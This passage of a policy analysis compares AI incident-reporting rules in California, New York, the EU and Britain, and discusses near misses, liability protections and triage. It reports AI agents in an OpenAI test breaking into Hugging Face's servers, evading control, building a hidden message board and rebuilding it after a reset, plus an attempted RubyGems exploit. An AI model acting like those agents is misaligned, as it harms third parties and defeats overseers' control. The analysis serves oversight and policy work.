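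New York's three-day reporting deadline looks the strictest but could fall last. Suppose a company learns on March 1 that its AI agent may have contributed to a death, and its lawyers take until March 21 to decide that this was a critical safety incident. New York's deadline would be March 24. California's would be March 16 if "discovering" an incident means learning of the event, but the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its lawyers finished. When a deadline runs from a legal conclusion, a company can gain time by reaching that conclusion slowly. The "reasonable likelihood" standard in Article 73 of the EU AI Act is harder to exploit because a company can't wait for certainty.

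So a company that detects an incident late usually breaks no deadline. If the false murder tip to Philadelphia's police had been reportable in California, the 15 days would have begun only when Anthropic noticed it. The laws do go some way toward requiring companies to look for incidents. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, which is hard to do without monitoring. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. But the company writes the framework, so it can make a modest promise about monitoring that is easier to keep.

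### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The wording of SB 53 mostly supports their conclusion.

The item on weights does not apply, because nobody was hurt. It would not have applied even if the agents had copied a frontier model from Hugging Face's servers.

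OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as conduct relevant to catastrophic risk. But rebuilding 41 servers and replacing stolen credentials costs far less than the law's $1 billion threshold. Even if OpenAI did lose control of its agents, the law's separate item on loss of control applies only if someone is killed or injured.

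The remaining item, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, drawing on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August, describes how the agents turned an internal tool for distributing code into a shared message board. OpenAI reset the board and fixed the flaws that had allowed it, but within two days a model that was still running had rebuilt it. This looks a lot like subverting controls. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

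It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques". Küsters reports that some of the agents had recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, but staff had no practical way to find such passages among millions of records, which was a bigger difficulty than concealment. A determined regulator could have argued that a hidden message board is deceptive in itself, and that a model able to break out and take over another company's servers shows increased catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyers could have answered that the agents were disobedient but hid very little.

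State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the narrow threshold on the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. That bill would have counted a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident if no user had requested it and it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify under that bill, though OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

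### Why OpenAI reported it to the EU anyway

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but this doesn't prove that it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
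- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these fits the breach neatly. Hugging Face kept operating, so even if it counts as critical infrastructure, the disruption was hardly irreversible. The OECD incident monitor records that the agents stole no customer data, which weakens any argument based on privacy rights. Harm to property fits best. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which interprets the same definition, includes the importance of the property and the permanence of the damage among its factors. Hugging Face could not undo the copying of four private code repositories, although it could replace its credentials.

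Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding and consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable and sets a separate deadline for reporting it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers a test. Küsters argues that it probably doesn't. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had not released. However, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale in Europe.

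The second argument seems stronger for this incident, though Küsters' may hold for future ones. An exemption for testing before release is hard to apply to a product that customers already use. But if OpenAI had run only the research model, the same break-in might have been exempt. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

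The results differ for several reasons. California requires injury or enormous damage for three of its four items and sets numerical thresholds for one of them, whereas the EU asks for "serious" harm and does not define the word. The Commission has also used guidance to extend its definition towards cyberattacks, and California has not. OpenAI probably also considered that an unnecessary report to the AI Office would do it little harm, while wrongly withholding one could eventually lead to a fine of 3% of its turnover.

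OpenAI did not apply the same caution to its other incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about its agents' use of the German wiki or about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers announced in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

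The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, about three weeks after the break-in. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models. The office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the requests as the first test of the rules. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. If either company refuses to answer on those grounds, a court may have to decide what counts as testing.

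### Proposals to cover training, testing and internal use

In a September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI sees important gaps in the existing requirements because the public learned of the recent incidents by means other than mandatory reports.

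This recommendation would have different effects in California and the EU. SB 53 already applies inside the laboratory, since its reporting form includes a question about internal use and its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release. Adding "testing" to California's law would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, because the harm would still have been too small. To cover such a breach, the state would have to lower its harm threshold. The EU's harm threshold is flexible, but the exemption for testing before release might remove an incident from the law altogether. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify how developers should report such cases through the Code of Practice, guidance or a dedicated mechanism. That would be quicker than amending the law, but guidance can't override Article 2(8) if a court reads the exemption broadly.

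In a post on August 21, OpenAI also argued that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A monitoring duty would address late detection, which a shorter reporting deadline can't do.

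OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year before it asked California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents an expert's view that the request may partly serve to protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same safeguards. OpenAI itself said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a reason to scale the duty to a developer's size and the danger of its models, and SB 53 already limits its penalties to large companies. Small firms should still monitor agents that are capable of breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

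### Britain's cyber bill

The UK has no general duty to report AI incidents. A company may have to report an incident under another law, for instance because it exposed personal data or interrupted an essential service, but an AI agent breaking its limits does not by itself create a duty to report.

That may change through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in autumn 2026. The bill updates the rules for essential services such as energy and health, and for digital and managed-service providers. As introduced, it would require them to give initial notice of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), in September the government broadened the reporting test by widening the data these organisations must consider.

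This would help with the victim's side of an incident. If an AI agent got into a hospital network, the hospital would have to report an intrusion, but the developer of the agent might not have to report anything. On October 12, the minister Kanishka Narayan announced further amendments on "loss-of-control" risks, which he said would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Ministers are separately exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems.

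Narayan did not specify who would have to report. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of a mandatory regime would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She also argued that reporting needs to come with proper oversight of agents as they run, because companies were reporting breaches months after they occurred. Her company sells security products, but the dates from 2026 support her point about late reporting.

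A cyber bill is also an awkward place for a general duty to report AI incidents. It suits cases where an agent breaks into a network, but not the false murder tip, where the model used a public form in the ordinary way and compromised no computer. If Parliament wants such events reported, it will have to define an incident by what the agent did rather than by what happened to a network.

### How the two routes performed in 2026

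Voluntary disclosure covered far more incidents, including some as minor as the incomplete visa applications. Fischer and Presta found that the state laws have not clearly covered any breakout. But the legal duties apply to every developer above the threshold. Meta declined the EU's Code, and several large developers are not among the named signers of the White House accord, but none of them can opt out of SB 53 or Article 55.

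The record on speed is mixed. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on the same day it identified its own agents as the source, which is faster than any of these laws requires. It waited a month to report the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. In September it pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). If it keeps the pledge, it will be quicker than California requires. A legal deadline matters mainly for the month-long delays, and only if the law covers the incident. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would have fallen below all three states' thresholds.

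A faster report to government also wouldn't necessarily help a victim or inform the public. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to notify an organisation whose systems an agent has broken into. It exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the annual summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will be anonymised. Google could therefore have reported Gemini's breaches to California on the first day and still have said nothing publicly for two months.

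Confidentiality may encourage a company to tell the agency more, but it doesn't guarantee candour. California's form asks only for a "short and plain statement", and a lawyer can write one that is accurate but uninformative. SB 53 gives readers some reason to trust fuller voluntary accounts, such as OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including voluntary ones. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

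The EU did best on verification. When Anthropic's first reply to members of Congress was incomplete, they could only write again, whereas a company that doesn't properly answer the AI Office's requests may be fined. California is weaker on this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about risks before legislators commit to detailed rules, but adds that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Under the current threshold, California receives almost no reports and so can gather little evidence.

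Penalties differ greatly. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that only just counts as large. It is a much smaller share for the leading developers, who would probably worry more about the publicity. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue is large enough to affect a company's decisions. Other US laws don't obviously fill the gap. The main US hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta see no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

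Voluntary arrangements can easily end when a company or a government changes its mind. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed its testing only by October. A statutory duty to report would have stayed in force despite that decision, at least for developers that do business in Britain.

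Voluntary guidance is easier to revise than law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on similar grounds, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That argument applies to the safety frameworks, which companies update themselves, but applies less to the reporting threshold. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "critical safety incident", the definition that failed to cover Hugging Face, so the legislature would have to change it on its own initiative.

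### Combining legal and voluntary reporting

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid system. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily. The public, journalists and watchdogs could also submit reports. All reports would include the same minimum set of information and go to an independent external body.

The proposal is based on a comparison with other sectors. When US healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, incidents went unreported and the reports that were filed were hard to compare. In cybersecurity, the federal government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandatory reporting in selected areas. CSET concludes that voluntary and mandatory reporting each have limits when used alone. Hospitals and AI laboratories differ in many ways, but the healthcare problem is already visible in AI, where one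 company publishes a detailed technical report and another confirms a breach when a newspaper asks about it.

The 2026 cases suggest which incidents might suit each reporting channel. The attack on Hugging Face is well suited to a mandatory report, since agents took control of another company's server and copied its data. The visa applications are better suited to a voluntary report, because they caused almost no harm but other developers could learn from them. The RubyGems case belongs in the public channel, because outside researchers found the activity and OpenAI disputes part of their account.

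A legal duty can also weaken voluntary reporting if companies decide they needn't disclose anything below the legal threshold. OpenAI treated Hugging Face and the German wiki separately in its reports to the EU, which is consistent with this. But regulatory pressure may also have encouraged the voluntary disclosures. OpenAI published a framework for disclosing lesser incidents in the same month that Euractiv reported the missing RubyGems notice, and shortly after the Commission had publicly warned the industry. Two cases are too few to tell which effect is stronger.

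Duplication is a more immediate problem. From January, a developer could have to report one serious incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU under different deadlines, in addition to sending voluntary notices to US federal agencies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's separate standard as being in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. The extra work need not be large, though. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's form will require the same four pieces of information as California's, so a developer could send both states the same page.

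Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against a company that chose to follow it.

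The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA probably doesn't qualify, as written, as a substitute for reporting under SB 53. It covers control incidents far more broadly than SB 53 does, but it leaves out misuse, such as using a model to build a biological weapon. SB 53 covers misuse when the harm is catastrophic. The agencies could make the guidance qualify by adding those cases and a firm deadline. Developers would then have a reason to choose the federal standard, since one report could satisfy both governments. California would also receive reports of agents that break their limits when no one is killed.

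California law requires the state to review every report that a developer files, but provides only that it "may" review reports from members of the public. If the office is short of staff, it could lawfully leave the public's reports unread. Yet outsiders were the first to raise the alarm about Hugging Face, RubyGems and the attempt on the Education Department's website.

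## Near misses and protection for those who report

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 did too little damage to trigger a legal reporting duty. Other industries collect reports of such events. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

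A near miss often has the same cause as an accident, but luck or a last safeguard prevents the harm. Near misses are also much more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of incident reporting in nine US industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event, but the ratio for AI agents is unknown.

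OpenAI's staff had several such warnings between late May and the attack on Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had reported the May events to a body that alerts other developers, Anthropic might have searched its own test records in June instead of late July.

Small slips and disasters don't always share a cause, though. Injury rates at BP's US refineries were falling before an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Similarly, a developer could halve the number of times its agents try to open forbidden websites without learning whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

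### What a falling count can show

An illustrative example shows why the larger numbers help. Suppose a country expects four serious AI incidents a year, introduces a new safety rule, and then has only two. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of two or fewer when the average is four is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) = 13e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.24.

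So even if the rule had no effect, about one year in four would look this good.

Suppose the country also collects reports of near misses, and the yearly count falls from 200 to 100. With an average of 200, chance usually moves the count by about 14 (the square root of 200) in either direction. A fall of 100 is about seven times that, and chance alone would produce it less than once in a trillion times.

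The calculation assumes near misses are independent, but AI agents may produce them in bursts. One badly configured test with hundreds of agents could generate most of a year's near misses in an afternoon. If all 200 came from four bad tests, the country would in effect have a sample of four again. It would do better to count separate causes as well as events.

A more serious flaw is that the count also falls when companies report less. Suppose 400 near misses happen every year and companies report half of them. Then one company loses a lawsuit because of something in its report, and companies become more cautious and report only a quarter. The count falls from 200 to 100 although nothing has become safer. Conversely, a developer that improves its monitoring will find and report more near misses, so its safety may appear to be getting worse when it is improving.

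A second source of information can help tell these cases apart. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

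An AI agency could make a similar check using events that victims and outside researchers discover. If they found 20 events and developers had already reported five of them, the agency could estimate that developers report about a quarter of events. The true rate would probably be lower, because outsiders tend to find the most visible events, which developers also have the most reason to report.

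### Reporting in nine industries

Wei and Heim use seven design choices to describe any reporting system. The right-hand column of the table shows those choices for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which many people consider the best voluntary system.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff report to NASA, the space agency |
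| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard (a flaw), situation (a flaw exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, and NASA then removes names |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Safety warnings and shared reports without names |

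The nine industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their main lesson for AI is that one reporting system can seldom serve both learning and accountability. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for those mistakes. Regulators therefore tend to run the mandatory systems, which mostly cover severe harm, while voluntary systems often do better under a body that can't punish anyone.

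Mandatory reporting systems can work well for severe harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from device manufacturers with a legal duty to report. They also cite a study of laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

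Pesticide incidents may be the closest match for AI incidents in one respect, because the people who notice the harm are scattered. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several federal agencies all supply or share information about pesticides. With AI, a hospital, a bank and the owner of a small wiki might each see part of the same fault. Separate channels for different groups can help. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation employees. But channels can become too numerous, as in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

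Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting systems, so their cases are better evidence of how to design a system than of whether AI developers would use one. They also didn't weigh the benefits of reporting against its drawbacks.

### What aviation offers pilots

The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have an obvious reason not to report their own mistakes to it. It started a reporting programme in 1975, after the crash of TWA Flight 514, but soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports because the industry didn't trust a regulator with them. NASA has no power over pilots or airlines. The programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports.

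Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs through another aircraft's path, but nobody is hurt. The pilot sends a report to NASA, whose analysts may call for more detail. They then remove the pilot's name and return the identifying part of the form, which the pilot keeps as proof of filing. If the same instruction is confusing other crews, NASA can alert the FAA without revealing who reported the problem.

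The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA can't use the report in an enforcement action. Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule but won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. This waiver depends on the pilot having filed within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it. It does not cover:

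- deliberate violations
- accidents
- criminal offences
- conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent
- pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names, so a pilot who crashes an aircraft can't use the reporting system to avoid the consequences.

NASA also runs a scheme for American railways, modelled on ASRS, but it has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports was evidently not enough. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, which may partly explain why ASRS did better.

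Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. The close cooperation that works in aviation might also let AI companies capture the agency meant to oversee them.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of airliner, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report about agents that rebuilt a deleted message board would identify OpenAI even with every name removed. And the FAA's waiver protects individuals from losing a licence, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers are more likely to fear being fired, and their companies to fear a lawsuit.

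### Why companies avoid being candid

Suppose that on March 10 an AI agent uses an open connection in its developer's test network to enter another firm's server. The developer's incident report mentions that an engineer noticed the connection on March 3 and left it for the next update. That detail is probably the most useful one in the report for other developers, because it shows that a routine delay was dangerous. But the other firm's lawyers can also use it to show that the developer knew about the problem and did nothing. The developer's lawyers would prefer to write that "a misconfiguration permitted external access", which is true but teaches other developers very little.

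Regulators and prosecutors could also use it, as Hoefer notes, but the legal risk is hard to estimate. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to hold developers liable under the main US hacking statute, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or new federal law. It may be unclear whether developers are liable under existing law.

On December 3, the Justice Department also announced guidance for assessing the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. A report might therefore help a company with federal prosecutors if it shows that monitoring stopped an agent within minutes, but not if it shows that staff ignored the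 alert.

Wei and Heim found that legal uncertainty and fear of liability are among the main reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Physicians may not do what they say in a survey, however.

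Fear of litigation can also lead firms to keep fewer records. For AI incidents, this might be worse than a missing report, since investigators often have little evidence besides the developer's logs.

### Ways to protect people who report

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keeps the report from the public and competitors | The agency may act on the report, and a court may order its release |
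| Limits on use in court | Stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence | Plaintiffs can still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses |
| Safe harbour | Reduces or removes penalties for those who report promptly and candidly | Private lawsuits and other authorities, unless the law covers them too |
| A recipient that is not the regulator | Separates reporting from punishment | The recipient can't force a company to fix the problem |
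| Whistleblower protection | Stops an employer from punishing staff who report | The company itself |

Limits on using reports in court suit near misses particularly well, because nobody has been harmed and so no victim loses compensation. If the same weakness later causes an accident, the victim can still use the company's logs, and lawmakers could let the victim use the earlier report too. That exception would make companies somewhat less candid, but without it a company could report a danger, ignore it and keep the report out of court.

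NIST is perhaps the nearest US equivalent to NASA because it understands the technology and can't fine developers. Companies would still want a written promise about what NIST would do if a regulator asked for their reports. Under the October guidance, developers can also share incidents and near misses with the NSA and CISA, so the promise would have to bind those agencies as well.

Developers also have a channel for reporting to each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, whose participants include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company can use this channel without telling a regulator, but its competitors hear about its mistakes.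 It is unclear how much the companies use it or what they do with the information.

A safe harbour can come with a financial cost for companies that don't cooperate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit, similar to a bond, before joining a reporting framework and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. It also proposes protecting them from legal liability that arises from taking part under a regulatory system. The deposit would need to be large to influence the biggest developers.

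Whistleblower protection is for cases where a company doesn't want to report. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also protects them when they report violations of SB 53. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

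The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a network engineer notices an agent posting on a public wiki, the engineer's job may not qualify, and the posts may not amount to a catastrophic risk. California has a broader law that protects workers who report illegal conduct, but a near miss may not be illegal.

In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online channel that accepts anonymous reports. This too is mainly for reporting wrongdoing. Most engineers who see a near miss probably don't want to accuse their employer of anything. A channel like ASRS would let them describe what happened without deciding whether anyone broke the law, but they would need protection from dismissal and from the confidentiality terms in their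 contracts.

### The White House's offer to limit liability

The Super Intelligence Force discussed liability at its meeting on November 12. Press accounts of its advice rely on a spokesperson's statement and an unnamed official, and they differ on whom the advice would protect.

According to Emergent, the Force urged federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, if they voluntarily report critical incidents. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) instead describes options to help critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It separately mentions reporting standards for AI developers.

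A bank that reports that an AI agent broke into its network is a victim, while the agent's developer may be responsible for the break-in. Protecting the bank would not make the developer more candid.

A White House memo of December 7 directs agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information voluntarily, including about incidents they have no legal duty to disclose, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Agencies should also examine their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. The memo concerns cyber threats to companies, so it seems more relevant to the bank than to the developer.

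Agencies can limit only their own enforcement. They can't stop a state attorney general from acting or a victim from suing, and those may be the risks that worry a developer most. Congress could go further, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps these protections in place only until December 11, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) notes that the government could have even less information about cyber threats if the law expires.

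The main objection to limiting liability is that it could protect negligent companies. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the US privacy group EPIC makes a related argument against a Senate bill that would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them. EPIC calls this dangerous at a time when AI is rapidly uncovering vulnerabilities in old systems.

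The same concern applies to the Force's advice. Suppose a developer ignores three warnings about an open test network, and its agent then gets out and destroys a clinic's records. If the developer reports the incident the same day, a broad safe harbour could spare it any federal penalty. The clinic could still sue, but without a regulator's findings it might struggle to prove what the developer knew. The drop in identity theft complaints also suggests that the threat of enforcement does some good, and a safe harbour would give up part of that benefit.

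Aviation avoids much of this problem by excluding accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders from protection. The published accounts of the Force's advice and the December memo mention no similar exclusions, though agencies could add them when they revise their rules. They could protect companies that report near misses and minor incidents, and leave serious harm to the ordinary law. GovAI recommends a pilot of safe harbours, together with independent investigations of serious cases and a requirement that developers plan how to fix their failures. The US government could also run its policy as a pilot, since it has a 12-month limit. To judge the results, it would need to know how many of the new reports describe events officials would not otherwise have heard about.

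### Which near misses to report

The US guidance defines a near miss by the foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which still leaves much to the developer's judgment. If an agent tries a blocked web address 10,000 times in a night, the developer could reasonably report 10,000 near misses, one, or none. A recipient who gets too many reports will miss the important ones.

A vague definition also makes it easier to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how US car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. Some denied that defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. A precise definition can also have loopholes. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. In states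 that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Wei and Heim list several ways to set a threshold, including by outcome, by how the system behaved or by which procedure it violated, and say it is unclear which would suit AI. A workable rule might require an individual report when a safeguard failed or only one was left, and a summary when safeguards worked as intended. The table applies this rule to four invented events.

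| Invented event | How to report it |
|---|---|
| An agent tries to open a forbidden website. The firewall blocks it. | Keep a record and include it in a monthly total. |
| A new model makes 40,000 such attempts in a week, far more than earlier models. The firewall blocks them all. | Send one report about the pattern. |
| An agent reaches the internet through a connection that staff thought was closed. An engineer stops it before it contacts anyone. | Send a short report within days and add the cause later. |
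| An agent finds a working password for another company's server and doesn't use it. | Report it at once and warn the other company. |

The monthly total should come with the number of test runs, because a hundred blocked attempts in 1,000 runs would be much more worrying than a hundred in the 141,000 runs that Anthropic checked in July.

GovAI proposes making near-miss reporting mandatory, whereas most existing systems are voluntary. According to Wei and Heim, researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. A legal duty to report can respect this principle if it penalises companies only for hiding near misses. To enforce that duty, an agency needs a way to discover hidden near misses, such as access to logs or protected reports from staff.

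The UK government is still studying how to identify and report near misses. According to the Cabinet Office, it will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". If those operators are the hospitals and utilities that the cyber bill covers, and only they have to report, the reporting system could miss an agent that escapes inside a developer's laboratory but never reaches a hospital or utility.

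The government also has to choose who would receive the reports. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand them and, like NASA, can't punish the people who send them. But it depends on developers for access to their models, so it would need clear rules on when to pass a report to a regulator. Britain has a precedent in CHIRP, an independent aviation programme that has taken confidential reports since 1982.

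## Judging severity and deciding when to escalate

An agency that receives an incident report first has to judge how serious the event is, a step called triage, while most of the facts are still missing. It may then escalate the incident, which means passing it to a higher authority at home or abroad. Officials who wait too long to escalate may lose the chance to contain an agent that is still spreading, but if they escalate too often, ministers start to ignore them.

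### The first hours

In the invented case of an AI agent moving through hospital networks, officials would need to establish:

- what is causing the damage, and whether AI has anything to do with it
- how far it has spread, and whether it could reach other organisations or countries
- whether it is still going on
- what nobody will be able to undo

Responders usually learn whether an incident is still causing damage before they learn what caused it. A hospital can see within minutes that its systems are still failing, but finding the cause may take weeks. The first decisions depend mostly on whether the damage is continuing and whether anyone can repair it.

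*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides reversibility into four layers, because an incident can be easy to stop but impossible to repair. The last column applies these layers to the hospitals.

| Layer | Question | When officials can usually tell | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Can anyone stop the process that is doing the harm? | Hours | Staff disconnect the networks |
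| Control | Can the responsible party direct, change or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks | The agent's operator finds and stops every copy |
| Technical state | Can engineers restore the earlier data, models and systems? | Weeks to months | Technicians rebuild patient records from backups |
| Society | Can institutions and public trust recover? | Possibly years | Patients trust the hospitals with their records again |

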